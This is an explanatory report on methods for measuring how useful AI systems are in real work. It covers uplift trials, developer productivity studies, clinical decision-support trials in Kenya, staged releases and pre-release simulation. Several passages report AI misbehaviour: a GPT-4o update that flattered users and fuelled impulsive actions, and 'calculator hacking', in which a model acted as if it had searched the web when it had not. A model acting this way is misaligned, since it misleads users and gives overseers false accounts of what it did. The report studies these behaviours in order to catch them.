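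The line also predicts 10.1 letters an hour for a model that scores 100%. But if a clerk needs six minutes to read the customer's letter and check the reply, the clerk can answer at most ten an hour, however good the drafts are. As the model improves, reading and checking take up a larger share of the time spent on each letter, so the office would gain more by making replies easier to check.

A curve can also flatten because of how the score is calculated. Raising a score from 60% to 80% halves the number of errors, and so does raising it from 80% to 90%, even though the second gain is only half as many points. Here the curve still flattens when the office counts errors rather than points. Halving the error rate from 40% to 20% brought one extra letter an hour, while halving it again to 10% brought only 0.2.

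Before drawing conclusions from the shape, the office should calculate the margin of error. Clerks differ in speed, and if the standard deviation within each group is 2 letters an hour, the difference between two groups of 30 has a 95% margin of

1.96 × 2 × √(2/30) = 1.0

The gain from R to S is therefore between −0.8 and +1.2 letters an hour. The curve may be flattening or getting steeper.

The office can get a much clearer answer from the same 60 clerks if each of them uses both R and S, instead of only one. Each clerk handles different letters with each model, and half the clerks start with R. Differences between fast and slow clerks then cancel out. If the difference between a clerk's results with the two models has a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin falls to 1.96 × 0.8/√60, or 0.2. The gain is then between 0 and 0.4, which rules out the earlier rate of 0.5. This works less well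 if using one model changes how clerks use the other.

### Comparing two models without an unaided group

Some of these experiments included a group working without AI, but a fair comparison group is getting harder to find. Developers increasingly refuse to work without AI, as METR found in its trials, and those who agree may also be slower without it than they used to be. *Cyborg evals*, a post about testing people and AI together, describes a hypothetical task that took an engineer eight hours in 2024 and now takes 20 hours without AI. If the engineer finishes it in five hours with AI, that is four times as fast as working without AI today, but only 1.6 times as fast as in 2024.

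A post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one. Participants don't have to give up AI, and evaluators can keep writing new tasks because they don't need old records of how long people took without AI. The tasks should be economically important, fairly hard and easy to grade. Each participant should do a task only once, since a second attempt is much easier.

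METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by Bravansky and Mahamud, describes a pilot of this approach. They randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further. The people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

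If evaluators measure how long each group takes to reach the same result, they don't have to decide how much a faster script is worth. But the ratio of the groups' times depends heavily on the result chosen as the target. Suppose people with the older model cut the script's running time from 100 minutes to 50 in their first four hours, and to 46 in the next four. A group with the newer model that reached 46 minutes after 4.4 hours would be 1.8 times as fast, but its script would then be only about four minutes quicker than the other group's. Evaluators should therefore also report both groups' results after equal time.

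METR ran the pilot to test a method and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full papers. The pilot used a single task, so recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise for that task but wouldn't show whether it holds for others. Speeding up a script is also easy to check, and the LessWrong post warns that experiments on such tasks will tend to show a larger speedup than engineers get in their whole job. METR's figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for research in general.

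Comparing two models also can't show whether either is better than no AI. In the letters example, moving from P to S raises a clerk's output by 53%. But if clerks with the office's old templates answer seven letters an hour, P slows them down, and S improves on the templates by only 31%. An office that has no AI yet needs the 31% figure, so its experiment has to include some people who work without AI.

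Speedups from successive upgrades also can't be combined unless they were measured on the same tasks. If they were, and one upgrade makes people 1.8 times as fast and the next makes them 1.5 times as fast, the two together make them 2.7 times as fast. But people change what they work on as AI improves, and METR treats this as a reason to measure old and new tasks separately. The LessWrong post gives the example of engineers who stopped building simple parts of web pages by hand once Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do most of that work. A later experiment on those parts would measure a speedup in work that hardly anyone still does.

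### When a model disappears

People rarely lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to their work, but in June 2026, three days after Fable 5 was released, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of its users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 of these developers on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 others who had never used Fable 5.

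The study measured the share of pull requests merged within seven days. After allowing for changes among the other developers, this share was 1.4 percentage points higher when the developers had Fable 5 than during the suspension (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). The study therefore found no clear effect of losing 10.8 points of benchmark score.

But the merge rate had little room to rise, because the same developers already got 92.7% of their pull requests merged before Fable 5 appeared. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else, so a merge mostly showed that the author was satisfied. Many developers also used Fable 5 little when it came back, naming it in only 26.9% of their pull requests. Hua estimates the effect on a pull request that used it at 2.7 percentage points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

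Hua also examined developers who moved to newer models within Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet families. The newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. In the week after switching, these developers got 2.4% more pull requests merged than those who hadn't switched, with an interval of −4.9% to +10.2%. A 10% gain would be worth paying for, so the title of Hua's paper overstates the evidence. Still, the data rule out an increase in merged pull requests close to METR's 1.8-fold speedup.

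The two results are compatible because METR fixed the task and measured time, while Hua's developers chose their own work. A developer who finishes a change in half the time may then take on a harder one or do work that never appears on GitHub.

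## Running a field study over months

METR's pilot comparing Claude Fable 5 with an older model gave each participant one task and eight hours. A field study follows people doing their own work in its usual setting, often for months, and compares what they achieve with and without an AI system. Over that time, people's habits change and colleagues may copy one another's methods. The evaluator has to decide which of these changes count as part of the system's usefulness, and choose a design that measures them.

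### What to assign at random

An office testing a letter-writing system can flip a coin for each letter to decide whether the clerk may use the system. Every clerk then works both ways, so differences between fast and slow clerks cancel out. Comparing the two groups of letters shows how much permission to use the system changes the time one letter takes, but it misses effects that spread from one letter to another. If a clerk reuses a paragraph from an AI draft in a letter she writes without the system, both letters take less time and the difference between them shrinks. If AI drafts pile up on the supervisor's desk, the other letters wait in the same pile, so the comparison misses the delay.

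Assigning the system to clerks instead of letters lets the study also measure how clerks change their work. A clerk who always has the system can reorganise her week around it and take on work she would otherwise have skipped. But colleagues still share advice, and the study needs more data because differences in speed between clerks no longer cancel out.

Assigning whole teams keeps most of the sharing within one group. Teams are also the natural choice when the outcome depends on several people, such as a customer's waiting time. The management researcher Angela Aristidou argued in 2026 for evaluating AI in teams and over months. But a firm with 12 teams has only 12 units to compare, no matter how many tasks they complete. If people often move between teams, the evaluator may have to assign whole sites, which usually leaves even fewer units.

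| What the evaluator assigns | What the comparison measures | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Effect of allowing AI on a single task | People hold back tasks they don't want to do without AI |
| People | Effect on all of a person's work | Colleagues share AI output, and people without AI drop out |
| Teams or sites | Effect including reviews, handovers and shared learning | Few units, so chance differences are large |
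| Start dates | Effect of getting the system earlier | Effects that grow with practice |
| Nothing | Difference between adopters and non-adopters | Adopters differ from everyone else |

### How many tasks a study needs

Some tasks take minutes and others take days, and this variation can make a large time saving hard to detect. Researchers usually analyse the logarithm of the time, so that the effect of AI is a percentage rather than a fixed number of minutes. If the natural logarithms of task times have a standard deviation of 1 and a typical task takes an hour, about two-thirds of tasks take between 22 minutes and 2 hours 43 minutes.

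Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, which they call 80% power. They also want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of tasks needed in each arm, with AI and without, is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the log times and δ is the change in log time that the study should detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With σ = 1, the numerator is 15.7. A 10% time saving means δ = ln 0.9 = −0.105, so the study needs about 1,400 tasks per arm. A 30% saving means δ = ln 0.7 = −0.357, which requires only about 125 tasks per arm. If each task takes two hours, detecting the 10% saving takes about 5,600 hours of work across both arms, and detecting the 30% saving takes about 500.

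A good forecast of each task's length can halve the number of tasks the study needs. Much of the variation is predictable, since people usually know which of their tasks are long. If r is the correlation between the forecast and the actual log time, adjusting for the forecast leaves a variance of σ²(1 − r²). With r = 0.7, this is about half the original, so the study needs about 720 tasks per arm to detect a 10% saving, or about 63 to detect a 30% saving. People must forecast each task's length before the coin flip, because someone who already knows that AI is available may forecast a shorter time, and the adjustment would then remove part of AI's effect.

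The formula also assumes that tasks are independent. If the evaluator assigns people, several tasks by the same person tell us less than the same number of tasks by different people. The evaluator therefore multiplies n by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per person and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. With 10 tasks per person and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. Each arm then needs about 350 tasks, or 35 people, to detect a 30% saving, and about 390 people to detect a 10% saving. Collecting more tasks from the same people has limited value, since even unlimited tasks per person would only reduce the 35 people per arm to 25.

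If each person works both with and without AI, their usual speed cancels out and ρ matters much less. But AI may still help some people more than others, so a study of ten people can give a poor estimate of how much AI helps their profession, no matter how many tasks they complete or how precisely the study measures the effect on those ten.

### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known trial that assigned tasks at random. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mainly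 used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with this equation:

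log T = α + β × AI + γ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the forecast time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. A simple comparison of average times would have given a slowdown of 34% instead of 19%. By chance, the tasks with AI were somewhat harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes compared with 106 for the others. The equation corrects for this difference. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it. If the correlations were similar for log times, the forecasts reduced the number of tasks needed by 35% to 41%.

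The width of the interval implies that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a time saving of about 20%. It was too small to reliably detect a saving of 10%, but its result is hard to reconcile with any saving at all.

Because the developers fixed their tasks in advance, they couldn't appear more productive by splitting work into smaller pieces. They could still do more work on a task than they had planned, but those who said AI had led them to do so were slowed down less than the others. AI was optional, so developers who noticed that it slowed them down could have stopped using it. In the screen recordings Becker and colleagues analysed, developers used no AI in 16% of the tasks where it was allowed and used it in 3 of the 54 tasks where it was forbidden. The measured effect therefore differs slightly from the effect of always using AI, but employers are unlikely to require that.

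Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. Developers who completed all their tasks were still 21% slower with AI, so unfinished tasks were not the cause. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks changed little, so a lack of basic practice probably wasn't the cause. One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. But a second developer later reported over 100 hours, and including that person's tasks would have brought the estimated effect of AI on experienced users' speed to roughly zero.

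AI slowed developers down more on familiar kinds of task, but it did not slow them down on the tasks where they had predicted it would save the most time. They could tell where AI would help most, even though they were wrong about whether it helped on average. A manager could use such judgements to decide where to try AI first, but not to estimate its value.

Becker and colleagues consider the slowdown some evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI achieves in practice. The study tested early-2025 models with experts working on large projects they knew well, so the slowdown shouldn't be used to predict what current models do for other people. The finding that developers can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down will probably stay relevant longer.

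### How the follow-up failed

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The group submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these results unreliable estimates of the real effect.

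The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, which are the tasks where AI saves the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

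A larger trial would not have removed the bias from developers choosing which tasks to submit. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half, and all tasks take equally long by hand. The average saving is 35%. If the developer submits only the first kind, the trial's estimate will be 10%. More data would narrow the confidence interval around 10%, making the wrong estimate look more certain.

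Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. Others had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. If a developer spends five minutes instructing an agent, 50 on other work and ten checking the result, the task has taken 15 minutes of attention but 65 minutes by the clock. The evaluator has to choose which figure to use before the study, depending on whether the employer cares more about the developer's time or the customer's wait.

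METR thinks the estimates are probably too low and that AI was more helpful in early 2026 than a year earlier. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates how much the missing data could matter. Across all the developers, tasks took 6% less time with AI. The reduction was 12% for tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. If half the tasks and developers were missing and would have shown gains near the top of the observed range, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large saving and did not calculate margins of error. The true saving could plausibly be several times the measured one, but this calculation can't establish that it is.

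### Six alternatives

METR has proposed six ways to continue this research. The first is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Developers may be more willing to give up AI for a few days than for months, and the evaluator can check more closely that they follow the rules. But a study of a few days can't measure learning or changes in how a team works.

The second is to give everyone the same task, as METR did in its later pilot. Participants then can't hold back the tasks where AI would help most. But the evaluator chooses the task, so the result depends on whether it resembles people's real work.

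Randomly assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none would also prevent developers from withholding individual tasks. METR expects this to make recruitment harder, since half the participants would have to give up AI completely. The study would also have less power because of the design effect.

In METR's other proposals, researchers do not randomly assign access to AI. They can analyse records of ordinary AI use, which are plentiful but don't show why people used AI for some tasks and not others. They can test agents working alone, which is easier to repeat but leaves out the human user. They can also use questionnaires, which are cheap and can cover work that isn't logged.

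In its report on its 2026 survey, METR suggests making questionnaires more informative by asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the value of employees' work with less bias than the employees themselves. It also suggests surveying the same people repeatedly and comparing their predictions with their later reports. In March 2026, for example, the median respondent said AI doubled the value of their work and expected it to multiply that value by 2.5 a year later. Repeating the survey would test whether people's answers are consistent, though they could consistently overestimate.

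METR also suggests combining a survey with an experiment. Its survey asked how much salary people would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29%, but the answers had no consequences for the respondents. In a future version, METR would take AI away from some participants for a month, with a known probability. This would give people a reason to answer carefully, and the month without AI could show how their work changes.

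### Staggered rollouts and comparisons with non-adopters

Many organisations won't withhold a tool from half their staff for long, but they often introduce it in stages. If they choose the order at random, the rollout becomes an experiment. Suppose a firm gives a coding assistant to four of its 12 teams in month 1, four more in month 3 and the last four in month 5. In months 1 and 2, the evaluator compares the four teams that have the assistant with the eight that are waiting for it. In months 3 and 4, the evaluator compares eight teams that have it with four that are waiting. From month 5 no team is waiting, so the firm can't measure longer-term effects this way.

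When a group of teams gets the assistant, the evaluator should compare them with teams that are still waiting for it, because teams that already have it may still be improving. Suppose each team resolves five more requests a month when it first gets the assistant, and 15 more after two months of practice. When the second group starts, each of its teams gains five requests a month. Over the same period, each team in the first group goes from five extra requests to 15, a gain of ten. If the evaluator uses the first group as the comparison, the assistant seems to reduce the second group's output by five requests a month per team, although it has helped every team.

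If people have already chosen whether to adopt a tool, the evaluator can compare how much adopters and non-adopters changed. Suppose adopters went from 40 resolved requests a month to 50, while non-adopters went from 40 to 46. The estimated effect is 10 − 6, or four requests a month. A before-and-after comparison of adopters alone would have given ten, which includes the effect of whatever made everyone more productive. This problem arose in a study by He and colleagues, when a company told all its engineers to double their output during the study period.

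This method, called difference in differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. The evaluator can check whether the groups changed by the same amount in earlier months, but people may still have adopted the tool just as they began a project that suited it. The method also assumes that adoption doesn't affect the comparison group. If adopters' extra code fills a shared review queue, non-adopters resolve fewer requests, and the tool looks better than it is.

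### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

In medicine, the outcomes that matter most are often rare, so field studies need many more participants. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports that language models did better than local clinicians on written cases from Kenya. It also cites a similar comparison in Rwanda, in which the models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale. Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, tested whether a language model helps clinicians with real patients.

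*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool checks the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must acknowledge a red signal before continuing. From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other clinicians it ran invisibly, so the researchers could compare how many red signals each group left unresolved. The study covered 39,849 visits.

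The first month was an induction period. At its start, clinicians who could see the warnings left one unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as those who couldn't see them. Penda found that the tool slowed down when many people used it at once, and cut its average response time to under three seconds. It also appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved warning then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't.

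Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the induction period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. During induction, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, with an interval from 3% more errors to 11% fewer. Someone who had stopped the study after a month might have concluded that the tool hardly worked. But we can't attribute the later improvement to practice alone, because Penda also changed the software and the coaching.

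The physicians judged care from written notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write better notes, so some of the apparent reduction in errors may come from better documentation rather than better treatment. When GPT-4.1 rated the notes, it found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, which was larger than the reduction the physicians found. Relying on an automatic grader would therefore have made the tool look more effective. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no outcome data. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

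A later trial used patients' health as its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without a nearly identical version of the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

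The trial was designed to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. The sample size calculation assumed a design effect of 1.5, which, with about 90 patients per clinician, corresponds to an intraclass correlation (ρ) of about 0.006. Even this small similarity between patients of the same clinician increased the required sample by half.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. But after adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw clinicians without the tool and 90 saw clinicians with it, while at another the numbers were 401 and 1,088. Korom and colleagues had less of this problem because Penda had divided the clinicians evenly within each clinic.

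The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. The trial doesn't rule out a benefit, because failures were rare and it was designed to detect only a large effect. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in even rarer events, such as hospital admissions and deaths, would take more than 100,000 patients.

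The clinicians' notes did improve with AI, and the odds that a record contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high. But clinicians often failed to act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92%. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified. This trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had coached clinicians during the earlier study.

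The groups were probably also less distinct than the design intended. They worked in the same buildings, and an error in the records system briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool. The earlier study had ended four days before this trial began. During that study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who used it, which suggests they were learning to avoid mistakes. If Penda assigned clinicians to groups again for the trial, many in the comparison group had recently used the tool and may have kept some of that skill, which would make the tool's measured effect smaller.

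Choosing whether to measure errors in notes or treatment failures is similar to the software firm's choice between merged changes and resolved requests. An evaluator can measure both outcomes if the plan states in advance which one will decide whether the tool is worth keeping.

### How long to continue, and what to do when the model changes

People may use a new tool enthusiastically for a few weeks and then lose interest, or they may struggle at first and improve with practice. The evaluator can tell these patterns apart by reporting results for each month after people got access. The plan should state which months count towards the main result, such as the third to the sixth.

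The length of follow-up after each task or visit also matters. Agweyu and colleagues think 14 days may have been too short for some benefits to appear. A software firm that judges code by whether a fix lasts 60 days has to keep collecting results for 60 days after the last fix.

A longer study also gives the supplier more time to replace the model. If people are working with and without AI at the same time, a new model doesn't bias the comparison, but the result is an average over both models. Suppose the first model saves 10% of the time and its successor saves 30%, and each handles half of the tasks. The study will report about 21%, which isn't the saving from either model. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the evaluator can't separate the effect of the new model from anything else that changed that month.

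The evaluator should record the model version for every task and ask the supplier to keep one version available throughout the study. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can randomly assign who gets the new model first, which makes the upgrade a small experiment. The results will still become dated. Agweyu and colleagues tested GPT-4o in the spring and summer of 2025 and published in June 2026, and they describe their findings as a benchmark for that time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

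### Testing people once the tool is gone

AI help can raise or lower how well people later perform without it, so a field study should also test participants without AI. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to a tutor based on GPT-4 did better during practice but worse afterwards without it. A version with safeguards designed to support learning largely avoided this harm. A benchmark score for GPT-4 would not have revealed the problem, because the harm depended on how the tutor used the model.

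A better model may not improve learning much. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, although GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 on reasoning benchmarks. The length of the study made no significant difference either. The result for ChatGPT versions is weak evidence against the claim that models with higher benchmark scores improve learning more, because the studies differed in many other ways and the analysis could have missed a real difference.

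Suppose an office randomly gives half its clerks the letter-writing system, and their results match those of the clerk who went from 20 letters a day to 30 with AI and 16 without it. The office can now compare them with clerks who never had the system. The figures are again invented:

| Group | At the start, without AI | After six months, without AI | After six months, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
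| Clerks with the system | 20 | 16 | 30 |
| Clerks without the system | 20 | 22 | – |

With AI, the clerks finish 30 letters a day, eight more than clerks who never had it. Comparing this with their own unaided work would overstate the gain as 14, because they finish only 16 letters a day without AI, while clerks who never had it finish 22. An office might accept this dependence if its system never fails, but perhaps not if it needs its clerks to spot errors in drafts.

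For a fair test, the office should give both groups a similar mix of letters and stop clerks from saving the hard ones for days when they have AI. It should also test unaided work for several days in a row, because a clerk who is slow on the first day may only be out of practice with the old templates. If she is back to 22 letters by the end of the week, she has lost a habit rather than a skill, which is a much smaller problem for the office.

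## Measuring usefulness from live use

People keep using an AI system after a field study ends, and most systems never get one. Ordinary use leaves records that an evaluator can check against a prediction made before release. Suppose the office with the customer letters plans to replace its drafting system. The new system did slightly better in tests on past letters, so the office forecasts that clerks will send 40% of drafts unchanged, up from 35%. It writes down the forecast and how it will measure the result, then introduces the new system in stages.

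### Releasing a system in stages

A new system starts with a shadow run, in which it and the old system both draft a reply to every letter, but clerks see only the old system's draft. This measures speed, cost and breakdowns on real letters. It also measures quality if reviewers compare some pairs of drafts without knowing which system wrote them. Both drafts in a pair answer the same letter, so differences between easy and hard letters cancel out. A shadow run can't measure what clerks would do with the new drafts. An agent that acts for the user needs dummy versions of its tools during a shadow run, because otherwise both systems might refund the same customer.

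Next, the office uses the new system for a random tenth of letters, and clerks read, edit and send its drafts. After 1,000 letters with the new system and 9,000 with the old, the difference in the share of drafts sent unchanged has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points. The office would therefore probably detect the five-point rise it forecast, but it would probably miss rare faults. If one in 5,000 of the new system's drafts contains a false promise, there is an 82% chance that none of the 1,000 does.

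The office then widens the release to half the letters and later to nearly all of them. This exposes rarer faults and problems that depend on volume, such as a queue at the supervisor's desk. A small random share of letters should stay with the old system, because otherwise the office can't tell whether a later change in results comes from the new system or from the letters. The office should also decide in advance which results would make it return to the old system.

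OpenAI uses similar stages for ChatGPT. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes automatic tests, hands-on checks by experts, and a small user trial that compares ratings and usage. In April 2025, an update to the model GPT-4o generally did well in the automatic tests, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

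No test before the release specifically measured flattery, and the trial couldn't make up for this because people often like a system that agrees with them. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so good ratings in the trial were weak evidence of usefulness. Anyone who judges a system by a live signal should ask whether the developer also trained the system on it.

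### How live signals mislead

A good result on any of the usual signals can have a bad explanation:

| Signal | Possible bad explanation |
|---|---|
| Clerks send many drafts unchanged | They have stopped reading them |
| Clerks make few later edits | They miss errors, or each edit corrects something serious |
| Clerks rarely repeat a request | They give up and write the letter themselves |
| Customers rarely complain | They haven't noticed the mistakes yet |
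| Reviewers approve most of a sample | They see the letters but not what happens afterwards |

The office can reduce some of these problems. It can record what each edit changes, since rewording a greeting matters less than correcting a price. It can also separate repeated requests from new ones, because a clerk who asks for the same letter three times is probably dissatisfied. Complaints come too rarely and too late to compare two systems over a week, but they can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for.

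Reviewed samples are the best check on the other signals, provided the office chooses them at random. Suppose clerks send 1,000 drafts unchanged in a month, and reviewers read 100 of them and find errors in eight. About 80 faulty letters have probably gone out, although with such a small sample the number could be from about 40 to 150. If the reviewers read only the letters that customers complained about, they would learn what goes wrong but not how often.

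### GitHub's search for leaked passwords

GitHub scans code for secrets, such as passwords and access keys, that someone has published by mistake. A developer who gets an alert investigates it and closes it. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* explains that a developer may close an alert about a real secret after replacing the key, after accepting the risk, or because the alert was blocking other work. Counting every closed alert as a false alarm would therefore give a system credit for hiding alerts about real secrets.

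GitHub wanted a language model to filter out false alarms from secret scanning, and set a limit on how far recall, the share of real secrets the system still reports, could fall. *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* reports that the filter removed 75.76% of a set of customer-confirmed false alerts, against a target of 65%. In a separate offline evaluation, the reduction reached 95% with recall within the limit. GitHub warns that such gains may not carry over cleanly to live use, and lists this among the difficulties it encountered. Neither post gives a live figure, so the size of any loss isn't public.

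One reason a model can do worse in live use than in tests is that test cases are often cleaner than real ones. In real code, the value the model should assess may be near others that look more suspicious, and the model may give a plausible explanation of the wrong one. A test with only one suspicious value per example would not reveal this mistake.

The mix of cases can also change the result, even if the filter works equally well in testing and live use. Suppose it removes 95% of false alarms and hides 2% of real secrets. In a test set with 500 of each, 25 false alarms and 490 real secrets remain, so 95% of the remaining alerts are real. If 1,000 live alerts contain 900 false alarms and 100 real secrets, 45 false alarms and 98 real secrets remain, so only 69% of the alerts a developer sees are real.

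An earlier GitHub product, which looks for passwords, also had problems outside the offline tests. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* dates the product's general release to October 2024. Before that, a private preview with selected customers exposed problems with unusual types of file, according to a summary on the developer site SegmentFault. GitHub used the feedback to add cases to its offline tests. A preview is worth running partly because it finds inputs that the test writers didn't imagine.

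### Simulating a release with past conversations

Developers can learn something about live behaviour before any user sees the new model. In 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described a method that OpenAI uses to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove information that identifies the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
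2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for unwanted behaviour of a kind not seen before.
4. Have a language model with fixed instructions check each reply for every known kind of unwanted behaviour. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

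Williams and colleagues tested this on three successive upgrades of the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. They tracked 20 behaviours, from hateful content to false claims about having used a tool. For GPT-5.4, the latest model, they fixed the forecasts before looking at how it had behaved in use, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases involving content that OpenAI's rules forbid, a behaviour became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted seven correctly. Because nobody knows before a release which changes will be large, the result over all 27 cases also matters. The simulation was right in 20 of them and the usual tests in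 16.

The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates, on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are always common and others always rare. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with the actual rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for the previous model's rates, so assuming that nothing would change would have worked almost as well by this measure. On the test that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance, the simulation did not beat that assumption overall, though it was closer to the actual rate in eight of the 11 cases with large changes.

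The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The previous model did this in 11 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have produced the same rates as real use, but the rates often differed, so the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause.

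Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return, and running an unreleased agent on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In an experiment with OpenAI's internal coding agents, one language model simulated the tools' responses and another classified the agents' work as simulated or real. At first, the classifier mistook simulated work for real work in 11.6% of cases. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the simulator also had a copy of the code, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services.

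### What a forecast of usefulness would need

Williams and colleagues built their method for unwanted behaviour, which a grader can often find in a single reply. Usefulness depends on what the person does next. A correct draft is of no use if the clerk doesn't trust it and starts again, and the simulation stops before the clerk responds. To forecast usefulness, the office would need a judgement about single replies that predicts the outcome it cares about. It could ask clerks whether they would send each regenerated draft, then use past letters to check whether the drafts they approved led to fewer corrections and complaints.

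The office should also regenerate replies with the old system, whose live results it already knows. Suppose clerks approve 45% of the old system's drafts in the simulation but send only 35% unchanged in real work, perhaps because they are less strict when no customer is waiting. If they approve 50% of the new system's drafts in the simulation, 40% is a more sensible forecast for real work than 50%. This assumes that the simulation overstates both systems' rates by the same amount, which the office can check only after release.

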